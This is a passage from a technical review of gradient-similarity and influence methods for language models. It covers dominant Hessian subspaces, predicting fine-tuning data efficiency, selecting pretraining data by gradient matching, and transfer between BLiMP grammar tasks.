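Looking at one component at a time does not solve this problem, because the pretraining gradients sum to zero in every parameter. Only differences between parts of the corpus can be informative. If code makes up 10% of a corpus and has a mean score of 0.09, the other 90% must have a mean of −0.01. We learn something about code from the 0.09 only because web pages or novels could have had the positive scores instead. Even then, the difference may have little to do with the fine-tuning task, because models tend to forget some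 documents whatever they learn next.

The rule is exact only for inner products. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the gradient is 3 for one document and −1 for each of three others. If the fine-tuning gradient is 1, the inner products are 3, −1, −1 and −1, which sum to zero, but the cosines are 1, −1, −1 and −1, which average −0.5. Cosines ignore the gradient sizes that made the inner products cancel, so a nonzero average cosine does not by itself show that the corpus as a whole helps or hurts the task.

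Large models also stop training before they reach a minimum of the pretraining loss, so the average pretraining gradient p̄ is generally not zero. The average inner product with the fine-tuning gradient f is f · p̄, and a positive value means that a small fine-tuning step would still lower the average pretraining loss. That would reflect unfinished pretraining as much as anything in the fine-tuning data. Scores summed over several checkpoints, as in TracIn, include points much further from any minimum, so their averages can be further from zero.

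### Directions that most gradients share

In the last of the four cases, the loss was steep in the parameter u. This made u dominate the gradient, but u converged almost immediately. Experiments with image classifiers suggest that real gradients are often dominated by directions like u.

The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss along it. In networks that sort images into k classes, roughly k of these directions usually have far higher curvature than the rest. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the small subspace spanned by these k directions. They used several networks, including a small one trained on handwritten digits and ResNet-18, a standard image model, trained on photographs. Each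 dataset had ten classes. The share started small and rose close to 1 early in training. After about 100 steps, the subspace changed little, while the space spanned by the next ten directions kept drifting.

If this carried over to comparisons between texts, a cosine would have to be larger to suggest that the texts are related. Unrelated directions in a billion dimensions are almost perpendicular, but in ten dimensions their cosine is typically about 0.3 in size. Two gradients that both lay mostly in the same ten dimensions could therefore have a sizable cosine by chance.

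The examples also don't need to have anything learnable in common. As a check that takes less compute, Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient, which is close to 1 when the gradient lies among the sharpest directions. The cosine averaged 0.96 or 0.97 for various networks trained on digits with the correct labels, and 0.86 when the labels were assigned at random. A network trained on random labels can only memorize them, yet its gradient still pointed mainly along the sharp directions.

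Gur-Ari and colleagues argued that if nearly all of the gradient lies in such a small subspace, learning may happen there too. Song, Ahn and Yun tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). They trained three small networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. Two of the networks classified digits and photographs, respectively, and the third, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), classified the sentiment of sentences. Once the share of the gradient's length in the dominant subspace passed 0.95, they switched to one of two altered methods. One kept only the part of each update inside the dominant subspace, and the other kept only the part outside it, which they call the bulk.

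When each update kept only the dominant part, the training loss stopped falling and in the long run crept upwards. With only the bulk part, the loss fell as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though this method discards most of every update. The networks were still learning when they switched, with the photograph classifier at about 53% training accuracy and the transformer at about 69%. Results were similar with several other training methods, including Adam.

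They explain the result with a loss of two parameters, ½(1000x² + y²), which is shaped like a steep-sided valley with a gently sloping floor. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so its cosine with the x direction is 0.999. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. To imitate the variation between batches, they randomly add either 100xy or −100xy to the loss at every step. With a step size of 0.0001, a gradient step in x alone moves x from 0.01 to either 0.004 or 0.014, with equal probability. The loss due to x goes from 0.05 to either 0.008 or 0.098, an average of 0.053, which is slightly higher than before. The noise pushes the parameters up the valley wall about as fast as the gradient brings them down, so x dominates the gradient indefinitely but the loss due to x stops falling. A step in y lowers the average loss by only 0.000025, but these small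 reductions accumulate.

In the digit network, Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the full training set, which removes the noise. The gradient left the dominant subspace almost immediately, and it returned when they brought the noise back. (At high learning rates the gradient also lines up with the dominant subspace without batch noise, for a different reason.)

This is a problem for both readings of a high score. If most of two gradients lies along steep directions, their cosine mostly compares the parts that training could do without. A high score would then be weak evidence of reuse, and would not even show that the two datasets move the model in the same direction over many steps. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but this similarity disappears under curvature correction.

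### Later work on the dominant directions

The dominant part is still useful. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) trained small image classifiers from the start with bulk updates alone. At low learning rates these networks often did about as well as ordinary ones, but at higher rates the training loss frequently blew up. In one network trained on 5,000 photographs, removing twenty directions at a learning rate of 0.1 left test accuracies between 20% and 33%, against 41% for ordinary SGD. The curvature kept rising throughout training, whereas under SGD it levelled off, so the dominant part seems to keep the parameters out of regions that are too steep. When they mixed the two parts in different proportions, more of the bulk gave lower training losses, but the best test accuracies came from mixtures weighted relatively more towards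 the dominant part.

When they switched to dominant-only updates at step 30 on the digits, the loss kept falling until about step 50 before it stalled, so the dominant directions do contribute to learning early in training. Fine-tuning on an unfamiliar task may have a similar early phase, in which a match along steep directions reflects real progress on both losses. A short fine-tuning run might end before this phase does.

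In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), including Song, worked out the mathematics for quadratic losses in any number of dimensions. They proved that when the dominant curvatures are sufficiently larger than the others, there is a range of step sizes in which dominant steps raise the expected loss and bulk steps lower it. The step of 0.0001 in the valley example is inside this range, which runs from about 0.00008 to 0.4 at that point. Their theorems on how alignment changes assume that the dominant directions make up a fixed fraction of all directions as the model grows. This assumption does not closely match the case of ten dominant directions among many thousands of parameters, so the theory is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting what a given network will do.

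Gradient similarity compares the gradients of individual examples, and *DOME* (Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues, 2026) looks for the dominant subspace in those gradients. It finds the directions in which they differ most from their average, treats these directions as a nuisance and removes them from each update. On image classification, the paper reports that this takes away most of the gradient's length without harming learning. Two examples will often point opposite ways along these directions, since they are where examples vary most. A nuisance of this kind would therefore spread the scores out rather than raise them all, so the highest and lowest scores might reflect it more than anything the examples teach the model.

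*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) defines the "bulk" by how the final parameters respond to changes in the initial ones. Song and colleagues define it by curvature, so the two sets of directions need not coincide. The 2024 paper reports that training restricted to its bulk makes almost no progress unless the bulk subspace has around 4,000 dimensions, while training outside the bulk works nearly as well as unrestricted training. Because the definitions differ, this result does not necessarily contradict Song and colleagues.

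All of this work on curvature used small networks, mostly for images, and the rule of one dominant direction per class has no obvious counterpart in language models, which predict tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The closest evidence for language models comes from Bernas and colleagues, who studied models from the Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT families at different points in training. They extracted a few prominent directions from the models' activations and found that far more of the gradient lay along these than along an equal number of perpendicular directions used as a control. This is expected for weight gradients, because each row of the matrix e aᵀ is a multiple of the activation vector a. If the activations lie mostly along a few directions, the gradients will too, and unrelated texts can then have similar gradients because of how the model represents text in general.

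### Agreement among fine-tuning examples

Two recent studies of gradients in large fine-tuned models help with interpretation because they connect gradient agreement to something that happens in fine-tuning. Like the experiments above, however, they don't compare fine-tuning data with pretraining text, and they look only at gradients within the fine-tuning task.

In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) asked whether one can predict how many examples a task will need. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from areas such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. For each task, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 was the untuned model's score and 1 was either human performance or the model's own best result, whichever was higher. They defined a task's data efficiency as the area under the curve of rescaled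 accuracy against the logarithm of the number of examples. A value near 1 means a few examples are enough.

Their predictor needs only 32 labelled examples, drawn from the 10% on which the untuned model is least confident. It is the median cosine between the gradients of all pairs among the 32. Its rank correlation with data efficiency was 0.675. They also fitted a straight line to 29 tasks at a time and predicted the one left out:

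| Predictor | Average error in data efficiency |
|---|---|
| Median cosine, low-confidence examples | 0.086 |
| Median cosine, random examples | 0.124 |
| Gradient length | 0.130 |
| Model confidence | 0.133 |

Je and Raffel chose the 10% cut-off after trying several on the same tasks, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is. But the correlation was also above 0.7 on ten further tasks, including some that require the model to write text. The measure was also the best predictor for a Mistral and a Qwen model. The slope of the line differs between models, so each new model needs its own fit.

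The first-order formula explains why such a predictor should work. If the gradients of a task's examples agree on a descent direction, a step on one example lowers the loss on the others, so a few examples have the effect of many. The prediction is the same whatever causes the agreement. The model may have a mechanism suited to the task that needs one adjustment, or every example may call for the same change of format, such as replying with a bare label instead of a sentence. Most of the 30 tasks are classification or multiple choice, and Je and Raffel counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly, so format could plausibly matter a good deal. They did not intervene on any component of the model.

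The weaker result for random examples fits the case of the head that already works. When the model is confident and right, little gradient remains, and the cosine compares the directions of small leftovers. (Je and Raffel suggest instead that uncertain examples are the most informative ones to train on, and leave the theory for later.)

Agreement also falls during fine-tuning. The measure averaged 0.210 across tasks before fine-tuning, 0.108 after training on 50 examples and 0.095 after training on 500. One explanation is that fine-tuning quickly makes the change that helps all the examples, and the changes that would still help differ from one example to the next. If similarity to pretraining text behaves in the same way, a score computed on the base model describes the first steps of fine-tuning much better than the rest.

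Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, compared fine-tuning examples with validation data. They fine-tuned models to tutor English speakers in ten African languages, using about 38,000 dialogues that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote from dictionary entries. With the fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, they computed the inner product between each training dialogue's gradient and the gradients of validation examples. Most dialogues had a positive average score, which they took as a sign that the data were good. (One passage of the paper puts it at all the dialogues, but the detailed account has "most".)

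High agreement is unsurprising in data like these. The dialogues have the same author and follow a few templates, such as quizzes, translation practice and grammar explanations, so when the model trains on one dialogue, almost any step towards that style should help with the others. The scores were also of little use for choosing data. A training run labelled "influence 90%", which presumably dropped the lowest-scoring tenth, matched the reference answers about as well as a run on all the data. Its text-overlap scores were 28.45 with Llama and 34.02 with a Gemma model, compared with 28.48 and 33.97 for the full run.

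The zero-sum argument also applies here, with the fine-tuning set in place of the pretraining corpus. If the model had reached a minimum of its average fine-tuning loss, the dialogues' scores would add up to zero for any validation set. A large majority of positive scores therefore means either that a few strongly negative dialogues balanced them, or that fine-tuning stopped while a step in some direction would still have lowered the loss on most of the data.

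## Choosing pretraining text by its gradient match to a task

A small training step on a document should lower a task's loss if the document's gradient matches the task's. If this holds over many steps, one could score a corpus against a task and pretrain a model on only the best-scoring text. Several groups have tried this, mostly in experiments that compare task data with pretraining text.

### Influential Subset Selection

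Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Farewell to Aimless Large-scale Pretraining*, wanted to pretrain a model with little compute for one task known in advance. Their method, Influential Subset Selection (ISS), starts from the influence function but avoids inverting the Hessian by considering the effect of a single gradient step. It ranks texts by the inner product f · p, where f is the gradient of a task example and p is the gradient of a pretraining text. They call this gradient matching and present it as an approximation to the influence function, but it is TracIn's estimate at a single checkpoint and does not correct for curvature.

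The procedure has five steps:

1. A keyword search (BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query) narrows the corpus to texts that resemble the task data.
2. A network with random initial parameters trains on the task's own training examples. It has the design of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. One output layer fills in the words, another predicts the task's labels, and both sit on a shared encoder.
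3. This network supplies a gradient for each candidate text, from the word-filling loss, and for each of the task's validation examples, from the label loss. To save time, only the encoder's last layer counts.
4. For each validation example, the candidates with the largest inner products go into the selected set. (In practice, ISS scores small batches, usually four texts at a time.)
5. A BERT-size network trains from random parameters on the selected text together with the task data.

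Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested ISS on eight text classification tasks in biomedicine, computer science, news and reviews. They compared it with standard pretrained models and with TLM, an earlier method that selects text by keyword search alone. The table gives the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy.

| Text used by ISS | ISS | TLM, same amount | TLM, full set | Standard model |
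|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 GB, short training | 84.11 | 82.93 | 83.78 (0.91 GB) | 83.82 (BERT-large, 16 GB) |
| 0.18 GB, longer training | 84.86 | 83.58 | 84.71 (1.21 GB) | 84.12 (RoBERTa-base, 160 GB) |
| 0.72 GB | 85.36 | 84.71 | 85.31 (3.64 GB) | 85.50 (RoBERTa-large, 160 GB) |

The claim that 0.45% of the data sufficed comes from the last row, since 0.72 GB is 0.45% of 160 GB. The 0.72 GB is an average over the eight tasks, with a range from 0.18 to 2.2 GB. According to the abstract, ISS outperforms models such as RoBERTa. It does outperform RoBERTa-base, but RoBERTa-large, which has more than three times as many parameters, stays slightly ahead. RoBERTa also needs pretraining only once for all eight tasks, while ISS needs a new selection and a new model for each.

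With the same 0.72 GB, keyword search alone reached 84.71, which also beats RoBERTa-base. Gradient matching adds 0.65 points to that, so most of the saving comes from pretraining for a single task on text that resembles it. Gradient matching adds more at the smaller sizes (1.18 and 1.28 points), although over half of the gain in the first row comes from one task, ACL-ARC, which has only 139 test examples. None of the comparisons used a random subset of the same size.

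The ablations suggest that the ranking is informative. On SciERC, a computer science task, the development score was 83.70 with the top 20% of candidates and 81.71 with the top 80%. ChemProt, a biomedical task, showed a smaller drop, from 82.82 to 81.83, and the news task AGNews hardly changed. Selection worked better with gradients from layers closer to the output. The text selected by ISS also contained more words associated with particular labels than TLM's did. For the news task, "business" made up 0.117% of the words in the ISS selection and 0.095% in TLM's.

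In a second experiment, Wang, Zhou and colleagues further trained BERT and RoBERTa on 1.7 GB of selected scientific papers. Both models averaged about 82.8 on four scientific tasks, compared with 82.3 for an earlier method that used 47 GB.

The main experiment cannot be evidence that the task reuses components built by pretraining, because the network that supplied the gradients had trained only on task data. Its gradients still helped to find useful text.

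### From documents to whole domains

Developers who pretrain a general model have to decide how much of each kind of text to include. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, sorted a web corpus into 26 domains and estimated how training on each would affect a set of benchmarks. Their score, group influence, adds up the gradients of a sample of texts from a domain before applying the inverse Hessian:

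−fᵀH⁻¹(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

They argue that adding up the influences of single texts would miss the interactions between them. But the formula is linear in the pretraining gradients, so it gives exactly that sum. Its advantage is speed, because it needs the slow multiplication by H⁻¹ only once for the whole group.

TiKMiX-D, the simpler version of the method, chooses the domain proportions by balancing high total influence, similar gains across benchmarks and a varied mixture. The new mixture must influence each benchmark at least as much as the previous one did. TiKMiX-M starts from this result, measures the influence of many nearby mixtures and fits a regression model to search for a better one.

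To test the score, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each of ten mixtures. Total influence had a correlation of 0.789 with average benchmark performance. With only ten mixtures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, adjusting the mixture along the way. The paper describes this both as a single change halfway through and as a change every 200 billion tokens. The average over nine benchmarks was 45.5 for TiKMiX-D and 45.9 for TiKMiX-M, against 43.9 for RegMix, a method that sets the mixture from small trial runs. At 7 billion parameters, TiKMiX-D averaged 56.0 on eight benchmarks and RegMix 55.3, though RegMix was ahead on three of them. The 80% saving in computation that the paper reports is for finding the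 mixture, not for training the model.

A further check compared the influence of each of 254 mixtures with a weighted sum of the influences of its domains. The correlations on three benchmarks ranged from 0.845 to 0.931. The formula is additive by construction when the parameters and Hessian are fixed, so the check mostly measures sampling error. The real effects of training on different domains may still interact.

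The influence of each domain also shifted as training went on, and the pattern differed between the two model sizes.

*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) selects individual texts at every training step by comparing the update the optimizer would make on each text, rather than its raw gradient, with a target gradient. It beat random selection by an average of 2.2% across ten benchmarks. It computes the target gradient from pretraining documents whose text resembles the benchmarks, because these gave a more stable direction than the benchmark questions themselves.

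### Why not simply use similar text?

Keyword search did most of the selection in ISS and takes far less compute than gradients. The argument for gradients is that a model may learn different things from two similar texts. A gradient also depends on the correct answer, which a comparison of inputs leaves out.

In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested the common assumption that a model does better on tasks that resemble its pretraining data. They compared multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult tasks, with the pretraining corpora of three models. Their six similarity measures included differences in word-pair frequencies, the cosine between text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) and how well a model predicts the text. Across the models and prompt formats, none of the 30 correlations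 between similarity and accuracy was significant after correction for multiple tests. The measures mostly did not correlate with each other either.

Among individual examples, too, questions the models answered correctly were not consistently closer to any pretraining document than questions they got wrong.

When Yauney and colleagues translated one task into several languages, however, the model did best in English, the main language of its pretraining data. The two strongest of the 30 correlations were for Flan-T5, a model fine-tuned on more than 1,800 tasks. Its accuracy was lower on tasks whose word pairs differed more from those in the corpus (correlations of −0.67 and −0.64), but neither result passed the strict threshold. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed real correlations, and Yauney and colleagues stress that they have not disproved the assumption.

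In one of their examples, a model could tell from the text of a forum post whether it came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science, but its accuracy fell to chance when it had to tell whether the post was written before or after noon. Both tasks use the same posts, so the text in each is nearly equally similar to the pretraining data. The gradients would differ because the correct answers differ.

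This does not settle which measure is better for selection. Yauney and colleagues studied why some tasks are harder for a model than others, while ISS selects text to help with a given task. A similarity measure can fail to explain task difficulty and still be useful for selecting text, as keyword search was in ISS.

*GRADIENTSPACE* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) compares embedding similarity with gradient similarity more directly. For each of 500 sentence pairs from a semantic similarity benchmark, it compares the cosine similarity of the two sentences' embeddings with that of their LoRA gradients in Llama-2-7B. The paper reports a poor correlation and shows a scatter plot, but gives no coefficient. Each pair consists of two sentences, so the result applies to pretraining text only by analogy.

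Other results in the same paper suggest that text predicts gradients at a coarser level. Sridharan and colleagues divided fine-tuning data into clusters and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each. With Llama-2-7B on a mixture of finance, stories, code and mathematics, accuracy was 59.1% with clusters based on gradients, 53.3% with clusters based on embeddings, 48.1% with a single adapter and 38.3% with random clusters, so embeddings captured a good part of the benefit. To choose an adapter for a new input, they trained a small classifier that reads only the text, and it chose correctly 99.4% of the time. If the correct choice means the input's gradient cluster, as the classifier's training suggests, then the text almost determines the cluster. Texts in the same cluster can still differ in their gradients.

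During pretraining, *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) computes the inner product between the target gradient and the gradient of each document the model is already training on, after rescaling for the optimizer. A linear model then learns to predict the resulting ranking from the documents' embeddings, so scoring new candidates doesn't require their gradients. Choosing documents by similarity to the average embedding of the target examples worked about as well when the candidate pool was two or four times the amount of text the model would use. With pools 16 to 64 times that amount, the benefit of embedding similarity levelled off and the learned score did better. Embeddings thus contain enough information to approximate gradient scores usefully, but plain cosine similarity does not weight that information in the best way.

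### When the highest scores choose the worst data

The clearest failure of selection by influence comes from training on one task to improve another. Kocijan and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on SNLI and tested it on MNLI. In both datasets, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kocijan and Bowman estimated how each SNLI example influenced the loss on the MNLI validation set, then retrained on selected subsets. Their study compares one task with another, and both tasks use the same labels, so the model can use one output layer for both.

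Keeping only the examples with positive influence, about 40% of the data, caused a large drop in accuracy on that same validation set. Keeping only the harmful ones caused a similar drop. Subsets from the middle of the ranking matched or slightly beat random subsets, and no subset beat the full dataset.

The ranking evidently measured something, because random errors in the scores could make selection useless but not so much worse than chance. Kocijan and Bowman found no obvious pattern in the selected examples. Without normalization, examples with large gradients may end up at both extremes of the ranking, which would leave more typical examples in the middle. They did not test this explanation, and they note that a lower validation loss does not always mean higher accuracy.

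The more recent *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) shows one way top-scoring examples can make a poor training set. It selected fine-tuning data from a pool that included school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and general instructions (Dolly). In all three runs, selecting the examples with the highest raw influence scores gave 1,000 mathematics problems and no general instructions, mostly with prompts of 30 to 66 tokens. The model trained on these problems had the lowest training loss of any method but got only 26.3% of GSM8K test problems right, compared with 38.9% after random selection and 55.3% after stratified selection, which spreads the choices over different parts of the pool.

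Influence scores were useful when something else kept the selection varied. Each score rates an example as if it were the only one added, but many examples that help in the same way are largely redundant. ISS may have avoided this redundancy by taking the best texts for each validation example separately, and OPUS samples from the candidates instead of always taking the top ones. Kocijan and Bowman's examples may have failed for a different reason, since both the highest- and lowest-ranked ones did badly.

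### Measuring influence by retraining

One can also measure the influence of pretraining data without gradients, by leaving some of it out and training again. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, did this for image classifiers. They pretrained 7,540 models on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes, giving each model a random half of the data. They then adapted every model to a target task. For a class C and a target image t, they defined

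influence of C on t = average output on t with C − average output on t without C,

where the output is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The averages run over all the models whose pretraining data included C and all those whose data did not.

Training on random halves of the data reduces the problem that duplicates cause when only one item is removed. ImageNet, for example, has over 100 dog breeds, and a random half of the data leaves out many of them together. The method takes just under 20 days on eight GPUs, although the same pretrained models can be reused for every target task.

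Jain and colleagues tested the influences by removing ImageNet classes from the pretraining data, and the results agreed with them. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, removing the most helpful ImageNet classes lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing the most harmful raised it from 81.16% to 83.64%. Pretraining only on classes related in meaning to the target classes gave 75.53%. Removing harmful classes raised accuracy on ten of the eleven target tasks, though these figures are the best over different numbers of removed classes, which favours the method somewhat.

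This is a good standard for gradient scores because it measures the outcome they are meant to predict, after full pretraining and adaptation. It also bears more directly on reuse. The main experiments kept the pretrained layers fixed during adaptation, so the adapted model had to use the features it already had. For instance, the CIFAR-10 images that the starfish class helped most had a similar shape, and those that the rapeseed class helped most were yellow-green. When a model mistook a dog for a horse, leaving the sorrel horse class out of pretraining made models label the image correctly more often.

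The method traces an effect to a class of images but doesn't show which component of the network is responsible. The shapes and colours suggest which features matter, but identifying them would require intervening on the network. Similar but smaller retraining tests exist for language models.

### What successful selection proves

If a model does better after training on selected text than on a random sample of the same size, the selected text helps. Both readings of a high gradient similarity predict this. Pretraining on chemistry papers will help with a chemistry task if it builds a component that the task later uses. It will also help if it merely moves the parameters to a region where the task's loss is lower, or teaches the model chemical vocabulary, even if the task doesn't depend on any component the papers built.

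Selecting pretraining text by the model components it shares with a task gives a similar result. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) ranks texts by how closely their most influential neurons in an existing model match those of the task examples. It reports an average improvement of 4.9% over random sampling on six benchmarks. If methods based on gradients, neurons and keywords can all find helpful text, the improvement alone cannot show why the text helped. The paper's better evidence about components is that switching off the selected neurons, 0.12% of the total, cut performance by 23.5%. This shows that the model depends on those neurons, but not that they had the same function before and after training on the task.

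Failed selection is just as hard to interpret. SNLI and MNLI require almost the same judgment, so a model trained on one very probably uses many of the same components for the other. Yet the SNLI examples with the highest influence made a worse training set than random ones. Failed selection therefore doesn't rule out extensive reuse, just as the successful selection in ISS did not require any pretrained components.

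To distinguish the two readings, a selection experiment would also have to track individual model components. One could pretrain one model with the high-scoring text and another without it, fine-tune both on the task, and find the heads or neurons that the first model's answers depend on. If fine-tuning reuses existing components, these should have done the same job before fine-tuning. If training on the selected text built them, they should also be weaker or missing in the model pretrained without it. Neither ISS nor TiKMiX included such an intervention.

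## Grammar tasks: gradient direction against shared parameters

Two tasks can have a low gradient cosine because training on them would change different parameters, or because it would change the same parameters in unrelated or opposite directions. Weber and colleagues measured parameter overlap and gradient direction separately for English grammar tasks and checked which better predicts whether training on one task helps with another. They compared the tasks with each other, not with pretraining text. They repeated the comparison at nine points during pretraining, so their results also show when the similarities appear.

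The tasks come from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 tasks in 12 groups called phenomena. Each task has 1,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

"Anything" is a negative polarity item (NPI), a word that needs a suitable context such as a negation. It is acceptable in "John did not see anything" but not in "John did see anything". A condition also works, as in "If John sees anything, he will be surprised". A model might have one rule that covers both contexts, or it might have learned separately that "anything" goes with "not" and with "if". Its accuracy could be the same either way, and comparing accuracy across models doesn't help much, because models that do well on one phenomenon tend to do well on the others. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reports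 an average rank correlation between phenomena of about 0.58.

Weber and colleagues studied how training on each task affects the others. They pretrained models with about 27, 70 and 203 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each task.

### Subtracting the ungrammatical sentence

The gradient of "John did not see anything" also reflects word order, verb forms and how often people are called John. To isolate the grammar of "anything", Weber and colleagues compute the gradient g⁺ of the grammatical sentence and the gradient g⁻ of the ungrammatical one, and subtract:

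g = g⁺ − g⁻.

They call this a gradient differential. They assume that a sentence's gradient is a sum of contributions from different aspects of grammar, so the contributions that the two sentences share cancel out.

The cancellation is exact only for "John" and "did". The model predicts each word from the words before it, so these two words make the same contribution in both sentences, provided the losses are summed over words, not averaged. The remainder includes the preference for "anything" after "did not see" over "anything" after "did see", which is the intended lesson. It also includes a preference for "not" over "see" after "John did", which has nothing to do with NPIs. If every pair in a task adds the same word, averaging over many pairs will not remove this second preference.

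The differential is also the gradient of a single quantity, the loss on the grammatical sentence minus the loss on the ungrammatical one. BLiMP counts a pair as correct when this difference is negative, and a small step against the differential lowers it.

This has an advantage for anyone looking for reuse. A head that already does its job may have almost no gradient under the ordinary loss. It can still have a clear one in the differential, because a wrong word with a probability of 0.01 has a gradient of 0.99 at the output. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, met the same problem with German articles. Their models were often so confident of the right article that its gradient was close to zero, so they used the gradient for a wrong article as well. (Influence contrast, a way of tracing outputs to pretraining text, relies on a similar subtraction.)

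Weber and colleagues then discard every parameter whose entry in the differential is smaller than 0.001 in size. On average, this keeps 5% of the parameters and 81% of the total gradient size. They fine-tune only the remaining parameters, for at most 20 updates. The method raised accuracy at least as much as training on the grammatical sentences with full gradients. It barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas training with full gradients made those predictions much worse.

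### Which measure predicts transfer

Transfer is the change in accuracy on one task after fine-tuning on another, as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. If accuracy starts at 80%, a rise to 85% closes a quarter of the gap to 100% and counts as 0.25. A fall to 60% loses a quarter of the original accuracy and counts as −0.25.

Weber and colleagues measure shared parameters by dividing the number of parameters that both tasks would change by the number that at least one would change. Two random sets, each containing 5% of the parameters, would have a ratio of about 0.026. They measure direction by taking the cosine of the two differentials over the shared parameters only. They also multiply the two measures. The table gives each measure's correlation with transfer.

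| Measure | 27 million | 70 million | 203 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of changed parameters | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Overlap × cosine | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Overlap is never negative, so it cannot be used to distinguish tasks that help each other from tasks that interfere, which probably accounts for much of its disadvantage. The result for the product surprised Weber and colleagues, who expected agreement over many parameters to matter more than agreement over a few. The fixed cut-off may partly explain this result. If one task's differential shrinks by half without changing direction, fewer of its parameters pass the cut-off and the overlap usually changes, although the tasks are just as related. A parameter that barely passes the cut-off also counts as much as one with a hundred times the gradient.

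Even the cosine explains only about half of the variation in transfer. Some of the rest is unavoidable, because the cosine has a single value for each pair of tasks, while training on task A may help task B more than training on B helps A.

The correlation of 0.69 is good evidence that aligned tasks share a descent direction, but not that they use the same components. The first-order formula estimates transfer from the cosine and the lengths of the gradients. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned under conditions that suit the formula, with few updates, plain gradient descent and all 850 of a task's training pairs in every batch. They chose plain gradient descent to keep Adam's running averages from interfering with the measurements. Adam rescales each parameter's update, so transfer might follow the cosine less closely when fine-tuning with it. The relationship also may not extend to pretraining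 text, where studies of forgetting find correlations near zero.

### Grammar or surface resemblance

Two tasks' gradients may agree only because the tasks contain the same words. To check this, Weber and colleagues correlated the gradient cosines with the tasks' shared vocabulary, the difference between their word frequencies, and whether they belong to the same grammatical phenomenon. In the largest model, the absolute correlations were 0.18, 0.27 and 0.44, respectively. For transfer, they were 0.16, 0.13 and 0.33. Sharing a grammatical phenomenon is the best predictor of both gradient similarity and transfer, and its correlations are higher in the largest model than in the smallest.

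But tasks that test the same phenomenon can also be alike in sentence length or the position of the word that changes, which a comparison of vocabulary misses. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) controls for more than vocabulary. It trains probes, simple classifiers that use the model's activations to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, on 40 BLiMP datasets and tests each probe on the other datasets. Accuracy was related to how similar the datasets were in length, vocabulary and activations, but it stayed well above chance after a regression removed the contribution of these similarities. This makes it less likely that surface resemblance explains all of the transfer. However, a probe shows only that the activations contain information about grammaticality, which the model may not use.

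Transfer also varies widely between phenomena. In determiner–noun agreement ("this book", "these books"), the tasks help each other, with an average transfer of 0.56 in the largest model and 0.24 in the smallest. In binding, which concerns what words like "himself" can refer to, the tasks hardly affect each other (0.03). Filler–gap dependencies average only 0.05, but with a standard deviation of 1.0, because some of these tasks help each other greatly and others do great harm. The average is −0.97 for irregular verb forms, which have only two tasks, one favouring participles such as "hidden" over "hid" and the other the reverse.

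In a filler–gap dependency, a word such as "who" stands early in the sentence and leaves a gap later, where the object would otherwise be. Weber and colleagues conclude that their models find subgroups of related filler–gap tasks but cannot reconcile them. The way the tasks are built suggests another explanation. Some contain pairs like the first one below, and others pairs like the second:

- "The man knows who the teacher liked." (not "that")
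- "The man knows that the teacher liked her." (not "who")

After "The man knows", the first task raises the probability of "who" and lowers that of "that", while the second does the opposite, so their gradients at this word are exactly opposed. The model has not yet reached the place where the gap would be, so no mechanism for handling gaps could satisfy both tasks here. Such a mechanism matters at the end, where the model should predict that the sentence stops if the clause began with "who" and continues with an object if it began with "that". One mechanism could do both, but the opposed gradients at the earlier word may outweigh the agreement at the end. If the interfering subgroups are of this kind, the interference is not evidence of separate mechanisms.

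### Growing alignment during pretraining

During pretraining, each task's differential grew to include more parameters. The overlap between tasks generally rose, and it was higher within phenomena than between them. Gradient alignment, by contrast, increased selectively, for tasks from the same phenomenon. Larger models aligned related tasks sooner and more strongly. The overall pattern of similarities had formed after the first few epochs and then mostly became more pronounced.

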